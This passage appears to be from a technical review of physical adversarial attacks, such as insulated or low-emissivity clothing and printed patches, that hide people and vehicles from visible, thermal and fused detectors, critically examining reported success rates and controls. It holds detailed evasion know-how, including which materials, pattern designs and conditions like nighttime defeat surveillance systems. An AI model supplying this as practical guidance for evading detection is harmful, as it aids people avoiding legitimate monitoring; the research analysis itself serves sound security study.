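Results across detectors also suggest that the patch's exact pattern matters less than the shift. On DroneVehicle, the strict ASR against COMO stayed between 59 and 64 per cent whether the researchers optimised the attack on COMO, YOLOv8 or another fused detector, C2Former. Four camouflage textures, ranging from rust to flowers, gave results within one point of each other. COMO had the lowest strict ASR of the three detectors on every dataset, so estimating offsets may help somewhat.

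A real patch can't move a person's thermal image off their body. Zhu and colleagues justify the shift as a model of the mismatch in moving scenes when the cameras differ in exposure or frame timing. Such mismatches do occur, and with a focal length of 800 pixels, a delay of about 0.2 seconds would shift someone walking 20 metres away by 12 pixels. But the person wearing the patch doesn't control the delay between the cameras, and the shift follows their direction of movement rather than whichever direction would most confuse the detector.

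The comparison can't show how visible-only attacks perform either. The researchers label AdvCam, HOTCOLD and several others as single-modality attacks, but they used CamoShift's own prediction network to give each one a matching thermal perturbation, so every attack in the main comparison altered both images. The closest thing to a visible-only result is the first row of the ablation, at 32.3 per cent. That figure rises to 53.1 per cent when the patch gains a thermal appearance, but the visible patch seems to have changed too, since it became less similar to the original surface.

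The ablation also can't separate the effect of mismatched positions from the effect of missing heat. When CamoShift moves the object, the thermal image shows only background at the original position, much as it does for a person behind glass. Some fused detectors miss such people without any attack. Erasing the object from the thermal image without pasting it back would show how much the misplaced copy adds. If erasing alone hid just as many people, CamoShift would be further evidence of modality bias and would reveal little about alignment.

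## Physical tests aimed at one camera

Physical tests give better evidence about security than digital ones because an attacker who wears a patterned coat only has to walk past the camera. They are also harder to control, since weather, posture and distance vary. Most physical attacks target one camera, using printed patterns to mislead visible-light detectors or patterns of heat to mislead thermal ones.

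### Why a pattern can appear in only one image

Ink changes a shirt's colours but hardly affects its temperature or long-wave emissivity, so a thermal camera records plain cloth. Wei, Yu and Huang, in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, give this as the reason visible-light patches don't work well on thermal detectors.

In strong sunlight, a high-contrast print may also appear faintly in the thermal image, because dark ink absorbs more sunlight than pale ink and the print can warm unevenly. This faint copy fades in the shade and at night.

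The object that carries a printed pattern can affect detection more than the pattern itself. A person holding up a printed board hides part of their body from the thermal camera, which records a plain rectangle at about air temperature. Tests with blank boards measure how much such a rectangle worsens a thermal detector's performance.

A colour camera does not measure the differences in temperature or emissivity that make up a heat pattern. Insulation inside a coat leaves its colour unchanged but lets less body heat reach the cloth above it, so that area looks cooler in the thermal image. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, made clothing of this kind that looks ordinary in visible light. They attribute the thermal pattern to infrared imaging penetrating the cloth. But most ordinary fabrics block most long-wave radiation,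 so the camera is more likely recording the temperature of the cloth's outer surface.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result in *HOTCOLD Block*, using warming and cooling patches. Wearing another garment over the patches hid them from view and hardly changed the thermal image. A pattern based on emissivity is harder to hide under clothing because the thermal camera responds to the emissivity of the outermost surface.

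Thermal patterns also have to be coarse, because heat spreads sideways and thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) argues that attacks on thermal detectors should use smooth, large-scale structures instead of the fine texture of visible-light patches, and reports a success rate of 92.59 per cent in physical tests. So even if attackers could reproduce a printed pattern in heat, they would have little reason to expect it to fool a thermal detector.

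### The objective these attacks share

For either camera, the attacker usually applies expectation over transformation, minimising the detector's expected confidence over the poses, distances and conditions simulated. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, also average over N people:

minimise over p: (1/N) · Σᵢ E_t [ fᵢ(t(p)) ]

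Here fᵢ is the detector's confidence in person i. As before, p is the pattern and t is a random change of view. Averaging over people favours a pattern that works on many wearers. Wei, Yu and Huang instead optimise a separate patch for each person, which is an easier problem.

The attack also has to lower the score of every box that covers the person to below the detection threshold. If three boxes have scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 and the threshold is 0.6, lowering only the first to 0.1 leaves the person detected. Many attacks therefore minimise the highest score among the boxes.

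A pattern can have a low average detection score and still fail from some angles. If the score is 0.1 from nine angles and 0.9 from a tenth, the average is 0.18, but the detector still finds the person from the tenth. Separate results for each angle and distance are therefore more informative than one overall rate.

Materials limit the patterns an attacker can use. A printer can produce almost any colour, but insulation either covers a given spot or doesn't, and that yes-or-no choice has no gradient to optimise with. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) solves this by optimising the probability of covering each part of the pattern, then rounding it at the end. *HOTCOLD Block* tries many candidates and keeps the best, which requires only the detector's output scores.

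### Visible-light patches and clothing

In 2019, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé printed an optimised pattern on paper, and the detector YOLOv2 failed to find people who held it. Later researchers moved the pattern to T-shirts and simulated how cloth deforms, but a shirt with a pattern on the front still failed when viewed from the side. Researchers then covered whole garments with repeating patterns or optimised the patterns on three-dimensional models of people.

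*AdvTiles* (2026) reports adversarial clothing with a physical attack success rate above 90 per cent at most angles around the wearer. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect in the same test, so irregular blotches of colour alone do not explain the result.

Patterns made for older detectors often do badly against current ones. *VFACamou* (2026) compares attacks on eight visible-light detectors and reports that AdvTexture, a repeating cloth pattern from 2022, had a success rate of 39 per cent against YOLOv8 and 12 per cent against YOLOv9. VFACamou's own pattern reached 66 and 56 per cent against the same two detectors, so they are still vulnerable, but it did much better against the older Faster R-CNN, at 93 per cent.

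### Adding heat

Xiaopei Zhu led the 2021 and 2022 thermal studies and the 2026 study of insulated clothing. The 2021 study used small light bulbs on a board that a person held. Each bulb appears as a soft bright spot in the thermal image, and the researchers optimised the positions of the spots.

The researchers first applied the visible-light method directly to thermal images. The resulting patch lowered the average precision (AP) of a YOLOv3 detector by 74.57 per cent, but it consisted of fine grey noise that was too difficult to produce with heat. The optimised pattern of bright spots lowered AP by 64.12 per cent in the digital test, while a blank patch of the same size lowered it by 29.69 per cent and random noise by 25.05 per cent. The drops are measured from an AP of 100, because the researchers treated the detector's output on unaltered images as correct, so the optimised pattern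 left an AP of about 36 and the blank patch about 70.

In the physical test, volunteers walked the same route with the optimised board, with a blank board and with no board, which gave 1,853 frames for each condition. The optimised board lowered AP by 34.48 per cent and the blank board by 14.91 per cent. Both effects were about half as large as in the digital test.

The blank board shows that hiding part of the body explains some of the drop. Any set of hot spots might also disturb a detector to some extent, and the researchers did not film a board with bulbs in random positions, so their tests don't show how much of the remaining drop depends on the arrangement of the bulbs.

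The blank board also gives a rough idea of how a printed board made for a visible-light detector would affect a thermal one. The print would barely show in a thermal image, but the board would still cover part of the person. A drop of 15 points in thermal AP would therefore not be evidence that the pattern itself had affected the thermal detector.

### Blocking heat, and what the controls separate

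The 2022 clothing used patches of insulation, which appear as dark areas in the thermal image. In digital tests against YOLOv3, the optimised pattern lowered AP by 87.7 per cent, a random pattern by 57.9 per cent and a fully dark patch by 30.1 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues then filmed five volunteers as they turned around at distances of 3, 5 and 7 metres. They had the same people wear four kinds of clothing and collected 900 frames of each:

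| Clothing | Drop in AP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% |
| Fully insulated | 22.8% |
| Random insulated pattern | 28.3% |
| Optimised insulated pattern | 64.6% |

Full insulation tests how much blocking the torso's heat helps on its own. It added about 19 points to the drop seen with ordinary clothing. The random pattern tests whether any patchwork of warm and cool areas would work, and it added only another 5 or 6 points. Optimising the pattern added 36 more, over half of the total drop.

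Insulating the whole torso may work poorly because it leaves a familiar shape. The head and legs stay warm, and the torso becomes evenly cool with a clear outline, much like a torso in a thick coat. Warm and cool patches break up the torso, and the optimisation finds the arrangement that most disrupts detection.

The 2026 clothing gives a cleaner comparison, because the random version contained as many pieces of insulation as the optimised one. Zhu and colleagues collected 6,000 images, a third for each kind of clothing, and tested them on YOLOv9. The figures are success rates in per cent:

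| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Random insulated pattern | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Optimised insulated pattern | 80.1 | 76.9 |

Arrangement alone accounts for about 54 percentage points both indoors and outdoors. This is the strongest evidence among the thermal studies that an optimised pattern has an effect beyond insulation. However, the random clothing seems to have had only one arrangement, so the test doesn't measure how much the effect varies between random patterns.

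The effect also depends on the weather. Above about 30 °C, the insulation's surface gets close to body temperature and the pattern fades from the thermal image. The person may also stand out less from the background in that heat, so detection doesn't necessarily improve when the attack weakens.

### Heating and cooling

*HOTCOLD Block* combines warming patches, which look bright in a thermal image, with cooling patches, which look dark, and optimises their size, shape and position against the YOLOv5 detector. The paper's attack success rate (ASR) counts only people whom the detector found before the attack, so it excludes ordinary misses.

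In the digital setting used for the main tests, the optimised patches had an attack success rate of 40.4 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for non-overlapping patches in random positions. With the most and largest patches tested, the rates were 89.9 and 88.4 per cent respectively. Optimisation makes little difference once patches cover enough of the body, so a high success rate alone does not prove that a pattern is well designed.

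The physical test used only 112 images from eight videos. The attack success rate was over 90 per cent at 1 and 2 metres but only about 34 per cent at longer distances, up to 4 metres. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the camera's low resolution (160 × 120 pixels), which blurred the shape of the patches at a distance. They report no physical test with randomly placed patches.

*HOTCOLD Block* also fails when the wearer turns around, because the patches disappear from view. Two later attacks address this by covering several sides of the body. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports a success rate above 80 per cent at most distances and angles. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) reports 91.86 per cent with cooling patches alone. Like *HOTCOLD Block*, both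 attacks use only the detector's outputs.

### Learned shapes and locations

Wei, Yu and Huang also used insulation, but optimised the outline and position of a patch instead of a complex pattern. In digital tests against YOLOv3, the full attack had an attack success rate of 93.6 per cent. Shape and position both contributed, as the rate was 59.7 per cent for the optimised shape in random positions and 54.2 per cent for other shapes in the optimised position.

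Their table also gives 0 per cent for using neither, but this may be the result without a patch. The researchers had selected images in which the detector already found the person, and they describe no test with both a random shape and a random position. If the zero is the result without a patch, it doesn't show that an ordinary patch hides nobody, and the experiment has no control for plain concealment.

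In physical tests, the attack success rate was 94.7 per cent from the front at 4 metres, 83.4 per cent at an angle of 30 degrees, 77.3 per cent at 6 metres and 76.7 per cent when the person sat down. The abstract overstates these results by claiming more than 90 per cent across angles, distances, postures and scenes. As with *HOTCOLD Block*, the physical tests had no control with a random patch.

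### Changing emissivity

The newest of these thermal attacks changes the radiation that a surface emits without changing its temperature. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, optimised a pattern of low-emissivity patches to make the detector's internal features for the person resemble those for the background. They also built a version with electrically adjustable emissivity so the wearer could switch patterns between scenes.

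Before the attack, the YOLOv5 detector found 98.7 per cent of people at distances of 2 to 8 metres. The table gives the physical ASR, in per cent, for fixed patches:

| Pattern | Indoors | Field | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94.5 | 82.4 | 52.8 |
| Optimised for fields | 93.3 | 91.2 | 31.0 |
| Optimised for urban scenes | 93.7 | 68.6 | 80.4 |

Low-emissivity surfaces partly reflect their surroundings, so warm buildings could weaken the pattern's contrast in a city. But this can't be the main reason for the general pattern's poor urban result, because another pattern made the same way succeeded 80 per cent of the time against urban backgrounds. The detector's response to the pattern seems to depend strongly on what is behind the person, so an indoor success rate of 94 per cent is a poor guide to performance on a street.

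The adjustable version did worse than the fixed patches. With the matching pattern, it reached 82.4 per cent in fields and 56.3 per cent in urban scenes. The abstract gives a figure of up to 91.55 per cent for dynamic patches in complex environments, but the results for the adjustable device do not support it.

### Comparing the results

The physical results below are percentages. "Plain covering" means a blank board or full insulation, and a dash means the researchers reported no such physical control.

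| Study | Principle | Detector | Measure | Attack | Random pattern | Plain covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2021 | Added heat | YOLOv3 | Drop in AP | 34.5 | – | 14.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2022 | Insulation | YOLOv3 | Drop in AP | 64.6 | 28.3 | 22.8 |
| Wei and colleagues, *HOTCOLD Block* | Heating and cooling | YOLOv5 | ASR | About 34 to over 90 | – | – |
| Wei and colleagues, learned patches | Insulation | YOLOv3 | ASR | 76.7 to 94.7 | – | – |
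| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Insulation | YOLOv9 | ASR | 76.9 to 80.1 | 23.0 to 26.5 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, general pattern | Emissivity | YOLOv5 | ASR | 52.8 to 94.5 | – | – |

These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies used different detectors, measures and detection thresholds. The clothing studies of 2022 and 2026 used a threshold of 0.7, the main tests of the learned patches used 0.5, and *AdvDyn* used 0.3. An attack that lowers a person's score to 0.4 succeeds under the first two thresholds but fails under the third.

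Other groups got much lower figures when they repeated the tests. The bulb and clothing patterns lowered AP by 64.1 and 87.7 per cent in their own papers' digital tests, but *HOTCOLD Block* measured drops of only 9.5 and 24.1 per cent. The learned patches had an ASR of 93.6 per cent in their own paper and 23.7 per cent in *AdvDyn*'s digital comparison.

Some of this decline may come from changes to the attacks. *AdvDyn* confined all the methods to the same regions, which removes much of the advantage of a method that optimises its own shape and location. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own attack than a competitor's. Still, the differences are large enough that the originally published rates should not be assumed to hold for every detector.

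Transfer to other thermal detectors varies just as much. *AdvDyn*'s pattern had a digital ASR of 85.8 per cent against RetinaNet and 24.0 per cent against YOLOv8. *HOTCOLD Block* reached only 4.5 per cent against DETR, a transformer-based detector.

The bulb pattern optimised on YOLOv3 lowered the AP of another detector, Cascade R-CNN, by 11.6 per cent in a digital test. But a blank patch had lowered YOLOv3's AP by nearly 30 per cent, so without a blank-patch result for Cascade R-CNN, there is no way to tell whether any of the optimised pattern's effect transferred.

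### What these attacks imply for fused detectors

All the experiments above tested detectors that use only one kind of image. They show that an attacker can corrupt one input to a fused system, but they do not show that the whole system would then miss the person.

*HOTCOLD Block* was later compared with CamoShift in digital tests that included fused detectors, but there it altered both images. In physical trials, Zhu and colleagues compared clothing designed for both cameras with ordinary clothing and with a random pattern and an earlier patch, both also made for the two cameras. None of those conditions tested an attack on only one image.

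To test this directly, researchers would film the same volunteers with both cameras while they wore optimised, random and ordinary thermal clothing, then run a colour-only, a thermal-only and a fused detector on the same frames. They would repeat the trials with printed clothing. The difference between the fused and single-camera results would measure how much protection the unaltered image provides.

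For independent detectors, the existing rates allow a rough prediction of how often the combined system will miss people. Suppose thermal clothing hides 80 per cent of people from the thermal detector, while the colour detector misses 10 per cent by day and 50 per cent at night. If the misses are unrelated and either detector can trigger a detection, the system misses 8 per cent of people by day and 40 per cent at night. An attacker who can choose to act at night may therefore not need to alter the colour image.

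Early and mid fusion are harder to predict. Several fused detectors did badly on ROTX-MP, the test set of thermally hidden people, although nobody had optimised a pattern to fool them. Clothing that targets only the thermal camera might therefore defeat such detectors even in daylight.

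## Physical tests aimed at both cameras

To hide from both cameras, an attacker has to change two images with a single object, such as a coat. Printing allows almost any colour but barely affects the thermal image. Insulating or low-emissivity surfaces do affect it, but their own colour appears in the visible image, whether or not it helps the attack. Each point on the coat is therefore limited to the combinations of colour and apparent temperature that real materials offer.

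Researchers can edit the visible and thermal images separately in a digital attack, but a physical attack must work on both cameras at once. CamoShift, a digital attack, moved people within the thermal image, which no clothing can do. Designers of physical attacks have placed two patterns side by side, layered one over the other, relied on outlines that both cameras record, and used colours that warm by different amounts in the sun. Each method has a drawback, such as reduced area, lower brightness or less reliability in bad weather.

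Of the six main attacks, researchers tested only three on detectors that fuse the two images. They tested the other three on a visible and a thermal detector running separately, and two of those mainly targeted vehicles.

### Two patterns, side by side or layered

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) describe *MAP* (Multispectral Adversarial Patch, unrelated to the mAP score) as the first test of a multispectral person detector against a physical attack. Zhu and colleagues instead credit an earlier attack that combined light bulbs with printed paper.

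MAP placed a printed pattern beside a thermal one that relied on differences in emissivity. The target was a mid-fusion detector, which used both images to make a single decision. The patch lowered AP by 90.79 per cent in digital tests and 73.34 per cent in physical ones. Its main drawback is that each pattern can use only part of the patch.

In 2023, Kim, Yu and Ro avoided that problem by covering a printed pattern with a transparent, low-emissivity coating (*Multispectral Invisible Coating*). The colour camera records the print through the coating, while the thermal camera records the coating itself. The coating blocks about 30 per cent of the light, which dims the print.

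The optimisation minimises the fused detector's confidence over many simulated views. It also lowers the scores of the candidate boxes the detector derives from each camera before fusion. According to Zhu and colleagues, the target was the same detector that MAP attacked. This detector appears to be the uncertainty-guided design that did badly on the thermally hidden people in ROTX-MP.

Kim and colleagues also optimised the visible and thermal patterns separately, which makes this the most useful comparison of single-modality and joint patches on a fused pedestrian detector. They used 1,151 surveillance image pairs of their own and 1,059 driving pairs from FLIR-aligned. The table gives the detector's AP in these digital tests:

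| Attack | Surveillance images | Driving images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 76.3 |
| Visible pattern only | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| Thermal pattern only | 80.9 | 64.7 |
| MAP, same size | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| MAP, twice as wide and tall | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| Layered pattern, both images | 12.1 | 19.5 |

On the surveillance images, the visible and thermal patterns lowered AP by 11.2 and 13.5 points when used separately. Used together, they lowered it by 82 points, compared with about 25 if their effects had simply added up. On the driving images, the joint attack lowered AP by 57 points, compared with a sum of 19.

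The linear model of fusion can produce the same kind of jump, because a person's score can stay above the detection threshold when one camera's evidence is erased but fall below it when both cameras' evidence is erased. AP is not computed at a single threshold, but a person who scores below many false alarms adds little to it.

The joint attack also altered twice as much image area as either single-modality attack, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for its advantage. A joint patch at three-quarters of the original width and height still lowered AP by 54.7 points, four times the drop from the thermal-only attack. Across both images, it altered only about an eighth more area than one full-size patch (2 × 0.75² = 1.125).

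Kim and colleagues don't report AP for a blank or random patch, so covering part of the person may account for some of each drop in AP. The modest effect of the thermal-only pattern doesn't contradict the ROTX-MP results, because window glass hides a person's whole thermal silhouette, while a patch hides only part of it.

MAP's results depended heavily on its size. It lowered AP on the surveillance images by 30.6 points at the same size as the layered patch and by 79.1 points at twice the width and height. (The text gives the second drop as 80.9, which doesn't match the reported AP of 15.3.) The limited choice of thermal surfaces weakened the layered attack only slightly. With three levels of thermal intensity, it lowered AP by 82.3 points, compared with 87.0 for a simulated version with ten levels.

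For the physical test, Kim and colleagues made a suit and recorded 30 videos totalling 5,400 frames. The wearer turned on the spot 6.5 metres from the camera and also stood 6 to 12 metres away. The researchers plot success rates by angle and distance but give no overall figure, so they compare visible, thermal and joint patterns precisely only in digital tests.

### An outline that both cameras record

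A pale patch of insulation on someone's clothes appears as a bright region in the visible image and a cool region with the same outline in the thermal one. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, therefore left the colour and material fixed and optimised only the outline. They attacked two separate YOLOv3 detectors, one per camera, with the goal

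max(f_vis, f_thm) < q

where f_vis and f_thm are the two detectors' confidence scores and q is the threshold. Both detectors have to miss the person, so the reported success rate is the right one for a system in which either detector can trigger a detection.

One detector is usually easier to fool than the other, and an optimiser that adds up the two effects may concentrate on the easier one. The researchers instead calculate the progress against each detector,

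progress = (original score − new score) / (original score − q)

and select shapes by the smaller of the two values. A value of 1 means that the score has fallen to the threshold.

Suppose the original scores are 0.95 for visible and 0.90 for thermal, and the threshold is 0.7. One shape lowers them to 0.20 and 0.85, which is progress of 3 and 0.25. Another lowers them to 0.65 and 0.68, which is progress of 1.2 and 1.1. The first shape has the larger total progress, but the thermal detector still finds the person. The second has the larger minimum progress, and both detectors miss the person.

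In digital tests on 120 image pairs from LLVIP, the optimised shapes hid 73.3 per cent of people from both detectors at once. Optimising the sum hid only 50.8 per cent, even though it lowered visible AP by 85 per cent and thermal AP by 67 per cent. Large drops in AP for each detector can therefore still leave about half of the people detected by at least one of them.

The researchers also tested circles, squares, rectangles and triangles of the same size in the same positions, which hid between 0 and 15 per cent of people. This is a good control for plain covering, and it indicates that the outline mattered a great deal. (The average AP drops that they give for these shapes, 20.7 per cent for visible and 11.7 per cent for thermal, are the sums of five values divided by six. The correct averages are 24.9 and 14.0 per cent.)

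However, they chose the 120 pairs because the detectors found the people in them with high confidence. They also optimised each shape for one person in one image pair, which is easier than finding a shape that works for many people.

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack by also optimising the patch's position, which raised the success rate against YOLOv3 to 83.3 per cent. Rates against five other types of detector ranged from 67.5 to 80.0 per cent. The Faster R-CNN results are identical to those in the earlier paper, which optimised only the shape, so the comparison between detectors may mix two versions of the attack.

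Both papers report the same physical test with YOLOv3. The default condition was a person standing indoors and facing the cameras from 4 metres away. The other rows change one thing at a time:

| Condition | Both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| Default | 73.5% |
| Turned by 15 degrees | 67.0% |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 46.5% |
| 6 metres away | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

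The patch kept much of its effect in most conditions but weakened quickly as the person turned. Including simulated angles in the optimisation helped, reportedly by an average of about 30 per cent. The researchers recorded 20 seconds of video, or about 200 frames, for each condition. Successive frames are almost identical, so these percentages are much less certain than if they came from 200 independent trials. The physical test also had no control with a plain shape.

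### Shape first, colour second

A uniform pale patch makes no use of the visible camera's sensitivity to colour. Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, kept the shared outline but filled it with an optimised colour pattern. They first chose the outline that most reduced the thermal detector's confidence, then kept it fixed and chose colours that reduced the visible detector's confidence.

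The attack targeted separate visible and thermal vehicle detectors, so the results provide little evidence about hiding a pedestrian. In digital tests, both YOLOv3 detectors missed 98.2 per cent of targets, up from 89.7 per cent with the shared-shape patch. The attack also needed fewer queries to the detectors, averaging 43 instead of 198.

A patch in a single optimised colour reached 90.0 per cent, so most of this success didn't depend on the colour pattern. Hu and Shi don't report results for an unoptimised patch, so it's unclear from their tests how much of that 90 per cent came from covering part of the vehicle. Against DETR, the transformer-based detector, the full attack reached only 50.0 per cent.

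In the physical test, the thermal detector missed the vehicle in every image at all five angles, which ranged from 30 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other. The visible detector missed it in 87.5 per cent of images overall, but in 50 per cent at one of the 30-degree angles. Both detectors therefore missed the vehicle in 87.5 per cent of images.

Hu and Shi don't give the number of images, but it may have been very small. At the other extreme angle, the visible detector's miss rate was 81.8 per cent, which nine misses out of eleven would produce.

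### Colours that become temperatures

In sunlight, a print can leave a faint copy of itself in the thermal image, because its dark areas warm more than its pale ones. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, made it the basis of their attack, using this formula for a surface in sunlight:

T_surface⁴ = αG / (εσ) + T_air⁴

Here α is the fraction of sunlight the surface absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is the surface's emissivity and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Long and colleagues give α as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white.

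In sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, with air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.95, the formula gives 106 °C for black and 46 °C for white. Real surfaces stay much cooler because moving air carries heat away, which the formula omits. The formula still shows how much the effect depends on the weather. If thick cloud reduces the sunlight to 100 watts per square metre, the difference between black and white shrinks from about 60 degrees to about 12, and at night there is no sunlight to maintain a difference.

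Long and colleagues argue that the thermal pattern is consistently observable because some solar radiation gets through in both sunny and cloudy weather. Their argument doesn't cover night, when a combined system depends most on its thermal camera.

To optimise the pattern's visible and thermal appearance together, the researchers trained a small network to predict thermal brightness from colour, using paired images of printed colour samples. The attack searches for one pattern that lowers the average detection score across visible and thermal images of many vehicles. They recorded the samples in stable lighting, so the predictions should become less accurate as the sunlight changes.

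Long and colleagues describe the targets as dual-modal detectors, but they give separate success rates for visible and thermal images and describe no fusion step. Their headline success rates appear to be averages of the two. On MSDrone, their own set of drone images, the patch hid 69.2 per cent of vehicles from the visible YOLOv5 detector and 73.8 per cent from the thermal one. For YOLOv8, the rates were 63.0 and 67.4 per cent. The headline figures are 71.5 per cent for YOLOv5 and 65.2 per cent for YOLOv8, each exactly halfway between the visible and thermal rates.

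An average doesn't show what share of vehicles escaped both detectors. That share could be anywhere from about 43 to 69 per cent with the YOLOv5 rates, and from about 30 to 63 per cent with the YOLOv8 rates.

Without the colour-to-thermal prediction, the success rates against YOLOv5 fell to 41.3 per cent for visible images and 20.7 per cent for thermal ones. This probably isn't a clean comparison between a visible-only and a joint attack. A pattern optimised only for visible images should do at least as well on them as one that also has to work in thermal images, but this one did 28 points worse, so removing the prediction must have disrupted the optimisation in some other way.

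The physical results are mostly example images and the ranges of distance and angle at which the patch kept working, but one comparison labelled as real-world includes controls. Single-colour patches succeeded 3 to 11 per cent of the time, while the optimised patch succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time on visible images and 75.6 per cent on thermal ones.

All the physical targets were vehicles filmed from drones. The temperature of clothing would be harder to control, because body heat warms the cloth and a pedestrian can walk from sun into shade within seconds.

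### Clothing that divides its surface

The clothing that Zhu and colleagues made in 2026 doesn't need sunlight or a layer over the print. Each point on the clothing is either printed cloth or a low-emissivity surface, never both. They describe a point's appearance as

X = p · (chosen colour, body heat) + (1 − p) · (fixed colour, low emission)

where p is 1 for printed cloth and 0 for the low-emissivity surface. Where p is 1, the attacker can choose any printable colour but has to accept the thermal brightness that body heat produces. Where p is 0, the thermal image changes, but the colour is whatever the surface happens to have.

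This keeps the print bright, but the two patterns now have to share the available space. It also complicates the optimisation, because p has to be 0 or 1 and changing it can replace a carefully chosen colour. The researchers handle this by randomly alternating what changes at each point. In each step, only the colour changes at some points, and only the choice of material changes at the rest.

Without this technique, the digital success rates were 67 to 88 per cent against the three fused detectors and 46 to 48 per cent against the separate YOLOv11 detectors. With it, they were all at least 98.8 per cent. But the straight-through estimator, an existing technique for optimising yes-or-no choices, reached 87 to 97 per cent, so the attack doesn't depend on the new technique.

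The physical test is the broadest of those on pedestrians. Five volunteers took part in groups of two to four. The researchers filmed them indoors and outdoors between morning and nightfall, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. They collected 116 videos and took 5,220 visible-thermal image pairs from them, one per second. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

| Clothing or patch | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, visible | YOLOv11, thermal |
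|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Random pattern for both cameras | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Shared-shape patch | 33.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Optimised clothing | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| Optimised minus ordinary | 58.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 51.8 | 52.8 |

The optimised clothing had an average ASR of 71.0 per cent, down from 99.6 per cent in the digital tests. Ordinary clothing averaged 14.2 per cent, so the attack added about 57 percentage points, which is a large effect but smaller than the ASR alone suggests.

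The random pattern also averaged 14.2 per cent. Wearing a mixture of printed and low-emissivity areas therefore had almost no effect by itself, and the optimised arrangement accounts for nearly all of the difference. In the digital tests, random patterns had seemed to confuse the early- and mid-fusion detectors, but that effect almost disappeared with real cameras. This weakens the suggestion that any unusual pattern easily confuses these detectors.

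The optimised clothing was most effective against the late-fusion detector, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.2 per cent. This detector merges its scores with ProbEn, in which a low score from one camera can lower a high score from the other. Late fusion is therefore not enough to protect a detector if the merging rule is vulnerable.

Frames from the same video share a person, a place and the weather, so counting image pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence. Five volunteers can't represent the full range of body shapes and postures. These main tests were also white-box.

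### How often both separate detectors miss

The average of 71.0 per cent combines separate results for the visible and thermal YOLOv11 detectors, but a system that runs both makes a single decision. If a detection from either is enough, the attack succeeds only when both miss the same person at the same time.

Suppose the cameras record 1,000 people in the optimised clothing. At the measured rates, the visible detector misses 612 and the thermal detector misses 644. Those numbers add up to 1,256, so at least 256 people must appear in both groups. At most, all 612 people missed by the visible detector are also among those missed by the thermal one. In general, if the separate miss rates are a and b, the joint rate lies between

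max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

and it equals a × b if the misses are unrelated. The same approach gives the results for a system that requires both detectors to agree, which misses everyone whom at least one detector misses:

| Rule and clothing | Lowest possible | If misses are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may trigger, ordinary | 0% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Either may trigger, optimised | 25.6% | 39.4% | 61.2% |
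| Both must agree, ordinary | 11.6% | 19.9% | 21.0% |
| Both must agree, optimised | 64.4% | 86.2% | 100% |

The actual joint rate under the either-or rule is probably above 39.4 per cent, because distance and obstruction make a person harder for both detectors to find. With the correlation of 0.43 from the 2016 KAIST experiment, it would be about 49 per cent. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from other detectors and from people who weren't attacking them.

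Even the highest possible rate, 61.2 per cent, is 12 points below the lowest rate for a fused detector. An either-or system would therefore have found more of these people than any of the three fused systems did. Keeping the detectors separate may not have caused the difference, because YOLOv11 is a newer design than the ProbEn detectors and also missed fewer people in ordinary clothing.

If the joint rate replaces the two separate ones, the average over the four kinds of system is between 63.7 and 72.6 per cent. If the two detectors' misses are unrelated, it is 67.2 per cent, close to the published average of 71.0 per cent. The larger problem is that an average hides how differently the same pair of detectors performs under the two rules.

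### Transfer between fusion designs

An attacker usually doesn't know how a system combines its images. Zhu and colleagues tested their digital patterns on eight systems. For the "ensemble" pattern, which targets all four kinds of detector at once, they minimised a weighted sum of the detectors' losses. In the table, each row is a system that the researchers tested, and each column is a pattern, named after the detector they made it for. The figures are ASRs in per cent:

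| System tested | Made for ProbEn early | Made for ProbEn mid | Made for ProbEn late | Made for YOLOv11 pair | Made for all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbEn early | 100.0 | 81.8 | 92.8 | 61.0 | 99.8 |
| ProbEn mid | 99.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 |
| ProbEn late | 11.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 38.2 | 99.4 |
| YOLOv11 pair | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| RPN early | 95.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 94.8 |
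| AR-CNN mid | 67.8 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 42.0 | 76.4 |
| RPN late | 96.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 78.6 | 97.4 |
| Deformable DETR pair | 48.6 | 70.6 | 91.8 | 70.4 | 99.0 |

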